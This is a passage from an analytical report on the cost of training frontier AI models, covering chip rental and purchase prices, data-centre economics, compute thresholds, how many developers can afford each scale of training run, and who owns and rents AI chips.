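The cost of a run can also be stated as the price of buying the chips. A company that buys its chips pays far more at the start than one that rents, but it still has them when the run ends. The purchase price, unlike the rent, depends on how quickly the company wants to finish.

Finishing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 14,500 H100s, as the table shows. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, the chips alone cost $376 million. A company willing to wait 200 days could buy half as many chips for half the money, although it would use the same number of GPU-hours.

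To train a large model, a buyer needs servers and a network as well as chips. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate these added costs with two multipliers. The first is the price of an Nvidia eight-chip server divided by the price of eight separate chips. This ratio was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100, and they use an average of 1.64 for chips without a known ratio. They then multiply the server price by 1.23, because the network that joins the servers makes up about 19 per cent of the cost of a complete cluster.

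Together the multipliers double the price. An H100 that sells for $26,000 costs about $52,000 once it is part of a cluster, and the 14,500 chips cost about $760 million. The ratios come from older generations of chips and may not fit the H100 exactly, but they agree fairly well with newer evidence. The chips in a Rubin rack make up about half of its price, even before the cost of connecting it to other racks.

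The amortised cost is the part of that outlay that one run uses up. Cottier and colleagues treat hardware as losing value because better hardware keeps appearing, and they set the rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the pace at which GPUs had been improving per dollar. A chip that cost $100 is then worth about $72 after a year and $52 after two. They charge each run for the value lost while it lasts:

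amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chips lose value at a yearly rate of 0.32 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10), and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the hourly rate. At $52,000 per new H100, a run of 34.7 million GPU-hours uses up about $67 million of hardware. Energy averaged 9 per cent of the total cost for the models in the study, which would bring the total to about $74 million.

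A single run of 10^26 FLOP might cost $74 million, $95 million or $760 million, depending on how the developer gets its chips. A company that already owns a suitable cluster uses up about $74 million in wear and electricity. A company that owns nothing can rent for $95 million, if someone will rent it that many chips. A newcomer that wants to use its own machines must raise $760 million, but it can then use them for other runs or sell them. Cottier and colleagues therefore recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of training over time, and acquisition cost for judging how hard it is to enter the business.

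The same study estimates that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, was $40 million. If GPT-4 followed the average for the models studied, about $18 million of that was for the accelerators, $12 million for the rest of the servers, $7 million for the network and $4 million for energy. Including experiments and other development work raises the amortised hardware cost to $90 million.

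The acquisition cost of GPT-4 was twenty times its amortised cost, while in the H100 example the ratio is about ten. The ratio rises when a run is short, since the owner then needs more chips for the same work, and when the chips are already old at the start, since they have less value left to lose. News reports of what a model "cost" to train can therefore differ twentyfold, even when based on the same facts, depending on which of the two costs they use.

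The study's rental estimates average about twice its amortised ones. According to the study, the rental estimates are too high for frontier developers, who usually own their hardware or have private agreements with a cloud company. By the method used for the table, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $20 million on rented H100s at 8 bits in October 2026, or $40 million at 16 bits. OpenAI's estimated amortised cost, as an owner, was also $40 million. Doubling that to estimate a renter's price at the time gives $80 million, which suggests that the price of such a run to a renter has fallen by between half and three quarters.

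The weak point of the amortised figures is the assumed rate at which chips lose value. At 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, an H100 should have lost about 60 per cent of its value in three years. In SemiAnalysis's price history, the one-year rent for an H100 fell by only about a fifth between the first half of 2023 and April 2026. Rent is not the same as resale value, because an older chip has fewer years of rent ahead of it. But a chip whose rent has fallen so little is not losing value as fast as the formula assumes, and an owner who used the formula would have overstated the cost of training runs in those years.

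### From the chip to the building

At the largest scale, a developer also has to pay for a building, a substation, cooling and power. Epoch AI has modelled these costs for a hypothetical data centre owned by a large US cloud company, filled with GB200 racks and supplying one gigawatt to its computing equipment. The data centre would cost $8.5 billion a year.

The model converts each one-off purchase into a yearly charge so that it can be added to monthly bills. The charge repays the purchase price over the asset's life and includes the return that the company's investors expect. Each year, it is 24 per cent of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13 per cent for the building, because buildings last longer.

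In the model, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 per cent of the total, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71 per cent and another 14 per cent for cooling and other overheads. Cheaper power therefore does little to reduce the price of a training run, although a gigawatt of it may be hard to get.

The lifespan of the hardware matters much more. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The dispute over whether cloud companies should write off their GPUs over six years is therefore also about how much training costs them.

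Those two figures also give a rough estimate of what the equipment in the model costs. At ordinary rates of return, shortening a server's life from seven years to three raises its annual charge by about a fifth of its purchase price, so a difference of $6 billion a year implies about $30 billion of servers and network equipment. The whole site costs more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. That figure comes from the main supplier and probably assumes newer and more expensive racks.

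At $2.8–3.4 million for a GB200 rack, plus its share of the network, $30 billion would buy nearly 8,000 racks, or about 570,000 chips. Spreading $8.5 billion over every chip-hour in a year gives an owner's cost of about $1.70 per GPU-hour, ranging from $1.40 with a longer lifespan to $2.60 with a shorter one. These are rough estimates, each built on the last, and they assume that every chip is in use at every hour. Even so, the owner's cost is far below the market price. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost the owner about $24 million, while a customer renting B200s in early December 2026 would have paid $92 million or more.

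Contracts for whole data centres show a similar gap. Cape Fear Advisors collected the annual prices customers pay per megawatt and found that they depend mostly on how long the customer commits.

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20 million |
| Five years (IREN, Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million |

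Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 million per megawatt is near the bottom of the five-year range and less than a quarter of the short-term price. The multiples are only rough, because the parties may measure a megawatt differently and the contracts may cover different services.

A low rate of this kind is not much help to someone who wants to train one model. Five years at $9.7–18.7 million a year comes to $49–94 million per megawatt, and Huang puts the cost of building a megawatt at $50 million. A customer who wants to pay close to the owner's cost has to commit about as much money as the owner spent. Someone who needs the chips for only three months avoids that commitment but pays the short-term price.

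### From a number of chips to a number of FLOP

The same arithmetic connects legal thresholds on hardware to those on total computation. A hardware threshold in effect limits computing speed, and total computation is speed multiplied by time. A limit on chips therefore implies a specific limit on FLOP only under an assumption about how long the chips will run.

The table shows how much H100s can do at 8 bits and 40 per cent utilisation.

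| H100s | 30 days | 100 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

A training run on 10,000 H100s is still below 10^26 FLOP after 100 days but has passed it after 145. A regulator who replaced a 10^26 limit with a chip count would therefore have to assume a run length. That assumption would go out of date, because training times for notable models have been growing by a factor of about 1.2 a year, according to a figure that Cottier and colleagues cite.

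Economics sets a loose upper limit on how long a training run lasts. Suppose a developer has a fixed hardware budget and a deadline for finishing the model. Buying later leaves less time for training but gets faster chips. If speed per dollar grows at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume for depreciation, the developer gets the most computation by buying about 3.1 years before the deadline (one divided by 0.32). Buying earlier than that yields less computation, because the extra speed available later would more than make up for the lost time. At the faster growth of 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025, the figure is 2.5 years.

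A legal limit on computing speed removes the main economic argument against very long training runs, which is that waiting for better chips would let the owner train faster. If the rule allows sixteen H100-equivalents, next year's hardware can only provide the same speed with fewer chips. The owner has no reason to wait for it and may as well start now and keep going. Better training methods are still worth waiting for, though, and few people want a model that takes years to finish.

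A limit on the size of a training run does not limit how many chips a company may own, since 14,500 H100s can complete a hundred separate runs of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. But the limit can be used to estimate how many chips a violator would need to break it quickly. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 480 H100s running for a month, about 145 running for 100 days, or 16 running for two and a half years.

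Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation, which shortens that last figure to two years. The number format can change the training time much more. Their draft measures H100-equivalents at 16 bits, where a Blackwell chip of the kind in a GB300 rack counts as about 2.5, so six would fit under a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents. Training at 4 bits, those six chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than eleven months. But the draft also limits total memory to that of sixteen H100s. Each of these Blackwell chips has 288 gigabytes, so only four would be allowed, and they would need about sixteen months.

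## Who can pay for a large training run?

A start-up can do a training run of 10^23 FLOP for well under $1 million. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting other people's models, trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The run used 384 H100s for 24 days, or about 221,000 GPU-hours. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $600,000.

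BigScience, an international public research project of about a thousand researchers, trained its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French state supercomputer in 2022. BLOOM took twice the computation of SmolLM3 but five times the GPU-hours, because it was trained on A100 chips, which are about a third as fast as the H100s used for SmolLM3. French research agencies gave BigScience free computer time worth an estimated €3 million.

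The table gives one or two runs for each order of magnitude. The developers published the GPU-hours for every run except Grok 4, for which the hours and the cost are both Epoch AI's estimates. For any other run whose developer gave no price, the cost is the GPU-hours multiplied by $2.74.

| Model and developer | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 2 × 10^23 | 221,000 (H100) | $600,000 at $2.74 an hour |
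| BLOOM, BigScience | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 million (A100) | grant worth €3 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, Allen Institute for AI | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million, stated |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million, stated |
| Apertus 70B, Swiss AI Initiative | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million (GH200) | $16 million at $2.74 an hour |
| Llama 3.1-405B, Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 31 million (H100) | $85 million at $2.74 an hour |
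| Grok 4, xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | 246 million (H100) | $490 million, estimated |

Developers of models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP include a non-profit institute in Seattle and a national consortium, the Swiss AI Initiative. The consortium, led by the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, trained Apertus on a publicly funded supercomputer with thousands of Nvidia GH200s, each of which contains an H100-class GPU.

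Several Chinese companies that publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) also trained models at this scale in 2025. Training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and 4.8 × 10^24 for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. All three are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they need much less computation than their size suggests. With 16-bit arithmetic and October 2026 chip rental prices, each of these runs would cost between $6 million and $9 million.

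### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report estimates a training cost of $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and later adjustments took 5,000. When DeepSeek's models became famous in January 2025, many commentators took the $5.6 million to be the price of building one.

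DeepSeek's stated training time of 2.788 million chip-hours is credible for what it covers, because it doesn't require implausibly high utilisation. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time requires each chip to sustain about 330 trillion FLOP/s, a third of its rated 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, and 330 trillion FLOP/s is only a sixth of the chip's rated 8-bit speed.

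The total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, according to the same passage of the technical report. It also excludes staff costs. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. If each cost as much as an H100 in a finished cluster, about $52,000, the hardware cost over $100 million. A company that already had the training method could have repeated the run on rented chips for roughly $5.6 million.

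### The largest runs

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from only twelve developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Most are very large companies or start-ups that had raised large sums, and one is Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The list may be incomplete, since Epoch AI found another 22 models that might have reached that threshold.

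Few of these developers say what they spent. Mistral disclosed the cost of its first Large model, and Epoch AI used that figure and a cloud provider's prices to estimate that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company later told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cost a few tens of millions, that it used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At October 2026 rental prices, that much compute would cost $32 million at 8-bit precision and $65 million at 16-bit, which fits Anthropic's account.

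In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, which xAI (now part of SpaceX) had released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run's 246 million H100-hours in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives a median of $490 million. Adding the hardware's depreciation during the run to the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also gives $490 million. This agreement doesn't confirm the number of hours, which both methods use and which is based on vague public statements by xAI.

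At the October 2026 rental price, the same hours would cost $674 million. A newcomer buying the machines would need about 102,000 H100s, or about $5.3 billion of hardware, to finish in 100 days.

Grok 4 also cost more than the historical trend would predict. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Growing at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the cost would have reached about $310 million by July 2025.

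Developers have probably carried out larger training runs than Grok 4's without announcing the size. In late 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he expected no pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, but it also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. Capacity has since grown. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in three weeks.

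The leading companies can also afford a run of 10^27 FLOP, which costs between $950 million and $1.9 billion at October 2026 rents, depending on the number format. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, it spends enough to pay for such a run every nine to eighteen days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing as showing $131 billion on hand, enough for more than 250 runs at the estimated cost of Grok 4.

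### Why the final run understates the bill

A developer that wants a competitive model has to pay for much more than the final training run. It also tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic training data, repeats failed runs and trains models it never releases. These costs help explain why Anthropic spends so much. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development (R&D) and less than a third to serving customers.

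*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures are for 2024 and came from earlier work at Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai had just listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their R&D compute spending.

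| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Each figure covers about a year. Because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the twelve months starting one quarter later. They estimated the FLOP of each model and converted the total to dollars with the usual formula, assuming a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for most of the work. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

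MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is too low because the spending total still includes video research. Z.ai's 12.3 per cent share for final runs may be too high, because the company reported only what it paid outside suppliers for R&D compute and may also have used its own machines.

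Another weak point in the estimate is utilisation during reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost of that phase, so the choice of range matters for models that had a lot of reinforcement learning. Still, no plausible correction would raise the estimate from a tenth of OpenAI's spending to most of it.

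These are shares of spending. The final run's share of the computation is probably larger, because chips sit idle between experiments and while engineers look for bugs, whereas a company plans its final run to keep them busy. Estimating a model's FLOP from its developer's research spending would therefore give too high a number, even after subtracting spending on other models.

Cottier and colleagues had given a much lower estimate, in which developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final training run. The OpenAI share implies a factor of about ten, and the MiniMax share a factor of more than four. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Cottier and colleagues tried to count the experiments, failed attempts and adjustments that belonged to a particular model, and relied mostly on evidence from GPT-3, BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B. Denain and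 Wu divided by a company's total spending on R&D compute, including basic research and models that were never released. The factor of ten therefore covers all of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and probably overstates the cost of making one model.

Staff are also a large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated that they accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra including employee equity, and between about a fifth and a third without it. For most of the models, they counted the contributors listed in the technical paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project, and put the cost of a full year's work at about $330,000. The number of contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, so GPT-4's $90 million of amortised hardware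 implies a full development cost of roughly $140–190 million, compared with $40 million for the final training run.

A company that follows others can read their papers, study their models and avoid ideas that failed, so it should use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they drew no conclusion because they had only three companies and wide margins of error. If DeepSeek's share in the year of V3 lay between Z.ai's and MiniMax's, and V3 was its only large final run, its R&D compute that year cost $25–45 million, four to eight times the widely quoted figure for V3.

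### What the cost of a run proves

Only developers that can obtain enough computation can cross a training-run threshold, so their number is an upper limit on how many will cross it. The relevant price is the cost of renting computation for the final run alone. Including research and staff costs would make the limit too low, because a developer can cross the threshold without them by copying a published recipe or accepting a mediocre model.

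This ceiling is strict for small actors. Someone with $1 million can rent about 10^24 FLOP at best, and can't reach 10^25 however skilled they are. For large organisations, the ceiling is so high that it explains very little about which of them train large models. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs at most about $190,000 at October 2026 rents, which nearly all of the roughly 20,000 US companies with 500 or more employees could pay. Most of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies could pay the $95–190 million for 10^26 FLOP, yet very few have trained a model of that size. The rest lack the engineers or a way to earn the money back, or find it cheaper to use someone else's model.

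We cannot predict from the cost of a training run how many organisations will attempt one. If training a large model became profitable for banks or car makers, the number of developers using more than 10^26 FLOP could rise quickly even if chip prices did not fall.

Organisations can also spend more than they earn. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged. Inflection, one of the twelve developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, was less than two years old when it did so. Governments paid for the computers used to train BLOOM and Apertus, whose developers could not have raised the money from customers.

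Cloud companies can get a developer over the ceiling especially cheaply by giving it credits to spend on their chips. At early December 2026 rents, the credits would have cost a company with spare Blackwell chips about a quarter of their value, if its costs were as low as those in Epoch AI's data-centre model. In a chip shortage, the company also gives up the rent another customer would have paid, so such gifts should become rarer.

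### How many developers there are at each scale

Published counts cover models more fully than the developers who train them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Twelve developers trained the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, an average of 2.75 each. If the same average held for models above 10^23 FLOP, about 120 developers had passed that threshold. There is no count for 10^24 FLOP, but the midpoint between the other two thresholds on a logarithmic scale gives about 100 models and 40 developers.

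The same source projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. At an average of 2.75 models per developer, 30 models would come from about eleven developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing capacity of five leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Each has more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the lower end of the range below is five.

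| Training run of at least | Rent at October 2026 prices | Developers by mid-2025 | Developers by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $95,000–190,000 | about 120 | 150–300 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $0.95–1.9 million | about 40 | 50–100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $9.5–19 million | 12 known, perhaps 20 | 15–50 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $95–190 million | 1 well documented, perhaps 2–4 | 5–11 |

The late-2026 ranges in the first three rows assume that the number of developers grew by a factor of 1.25 to 2.5 in eighteen months. No survey supports that factor, so the ranges are rough guesses. The ratio of models to developers is also uncertain. Some companies, such as Alibaba, release many mid-sized models, so the true number of developers could be lower than estimated. It could also be higher, because some companies train models for their own use and never announce them. The estimates for 10^23 FLOP could easily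 be off by a factor of two.

### Do cheap, capable models show that cost is no barrier?

In early 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, built a model called s1 that outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost about $19 at October 2026 rental prices. If a model that can compete with OpenAI's costs $19 to train, the prices in the table above seem irrelevant.

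But the researchers made s1 by further training Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens and released for anyone to download. Qwen2.5-32B's pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $6.7 million at 16 bits. For the further training, they used 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The $19 covered only this last step, and Alibaba and Google had already spent many millions on the models it relied on.

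Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is cheap because it uses so little data. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens, which is ample for most purposes, takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about $4,600 in rent at 16-bit precision, while the original run would cost $72 million. DeepSeek said that turning its V3 model into R1, a reasoning model, cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the stated cost of training V3.

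Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, as s1 was trained on Gemini's. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 13 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, buying them would have cost $130,000. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on them would have cost about $1,500.

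Distillation saves a developer much of the work of finding out what good training data looks like, but the student model must first learn a language and a great deal about the world in pre-training. Its developer either pays for that pre-training or downloads a model that someone else has pre-trained. Distillation therefore reduces research spending much more than it reduces the FLOP needed to train a model from scratch.

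The objection is partly right even about training from scratch. Developers get more from each FLOP than they used to, as DeepSeek-V2's high benchmark scores for its training compute suggest. A fixed budget buys a more capable model each year, even when chip rents are rising. But the cost ceiling applies to FLOP, and the budget still buys a limited number of them.

The ceiling is a much weaker guide to how many people can have a capable model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and anyone with a few thousand dollars can adapt it. A rule that counts only new computation would count about 10^19 FLOP for s1, an adapted model. That is about 350,000 times less than the original training run, which gave s1 most of its ability.

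## Who owns the chips, and who can rent them?

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their share of the computing power it tracks rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. A developer with $95 million to spend on a run of 10^26 FLOP still has to find someone who will supply 14,500 linked H100s, and few companies outside this group have that many.

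The table gives holdings at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. The combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and the figure for everyone else are what remains after subtracting the other estimates.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 million | 35% |
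| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else, including all Chinese companies | about 4.3 million | 22% |

According to Epoch AI, Google is the largest owner of AI chips because it has its own TPUs as well as a large stock of Nvidia chips. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

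### How sales become ownership shares

Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers, so Epoch AI reconstructs one, starting from the number of chips sold. For most of 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it said its top five customers accounted for slightly over half.

Epoch AI divides that half between companies using estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. The analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88 per cent of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 21 per cent. The same calculation gives 11 per cent for Meta and 8 per cent each for Amazon and Google.

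Big buyers also pay less per chip, so their money buys more chips than the average customer's. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, their chips per dollar, relative to the average, are:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Companies that make up half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10 per cent receive 3 to 6 per cent more chips than would be expected from their spending. Epoch AI then compares its estimates with each company's investment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That seemed implausible for a company expanding so fast in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent.

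Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. For chips up to the end of 2025, it counts all TPUs as owned by Google and all Trainium chips as owned by Amazon, the companies that designed them. It estimates how many chips CoreWeave owns from the electrical capacity the company reports, and how many xAI owns from the size of its data centres in Memphis.

The five companies' combined share is more reliable than the individual shares, because Nvidia's own statements limit how far the total can be wrong, while the individual shares depend on a few analysts whose figures mostly date from 2024. The shares are also based on chips sold rather than chips in use. If installation takes three to six months, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

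The five companies' share may not keep rising. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew fastest to customers outside this group, although Google and Amazon can still add chips they design themselves.

Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia computing power, or more than 3 million H100-equivalents. Dozens of neoclouds may hold most of it. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote but companies usually own, accounted for 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and overlap heavily with the neoclouds. The "other" category in Epoch AI's charts also includes some known owners, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

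These estimates use "owner" informally. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses the chips, Oracle buys them, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site. Epoch AI counts Oracle as the chips' owner. A law that put duties on whoever "holds" AI chips would have to specify which of these four companies it covered.

### Owning and using

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, mostly on long contracts. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

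In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | parent company |
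| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | mostly parent company |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

The OpenAI estimate has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar number, 1.64 million chips.

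Anthropic's figure depends on OpenAI's estimate, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, but a rival's estimate is weak evidence. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI laboratories, advertising and, at Google, cloud customers.

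Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between 38 and 51 per cent of the chips then running. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly put the share at probably under half. The other chips ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and scientific software. A lot of hardware that could train a large model is therefore used for other work, and much of that hardware is in the data centres of the same five owners.

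Rented capacity can also change hands quickly. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX had delivered all the contracted capacity. From early 2027, the contract allows cancellation at 90 days' notice. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement lasting until June 2029.

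Anthropic is also becoming a chip owner. It has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs from Broadcom, which mentioned one gigawatt for 2026. Epoch AI equates a gigawatt to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

### What renting changes

A cluster of 145 H100s, enough for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $7.5 million to buy or $950,000 to rent for the length of the run.

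The developer gets this saving only if a provider will rent out all the chips, joined by fast links, for just those 100 days. A minimum contract length can cancel most of the saving. At the March 2026 one-year rate of $2.35 per chip-hour, 145 H100s cost $3 million for the year, three times the price of the hours the run needs. The developer could sublet the chips for the rest of the year. It could also rent only 40 chips and let the run take the full year, which would cost about $815,000, but the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

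### The shortage of 2026

In early 2026 even small clusters were hard to find. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked had none left. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Customers who wanted a new Blackwell cluster had to wait until June or July, and other customers had already booked all the capacity due to start running before August or September.

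SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the largest cloud companies would have spent even more if factories could have made enough advanced logic chips and memory. It names TSMC's N3 process, used to make advanced logic chips, as one of the tightest constraints. In earlier years the main constraints were chip packaging and electricity for data centres.

Large AI laboratories and the biggest cloud companies got most of the new supply. They sign contracts of four or five years, often for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power about 24,000 to 48,000 chips in GB300 racks. Start-ups and smaller laboratories usually want one to three years. Customers who rent by the hour mostly get what is left.

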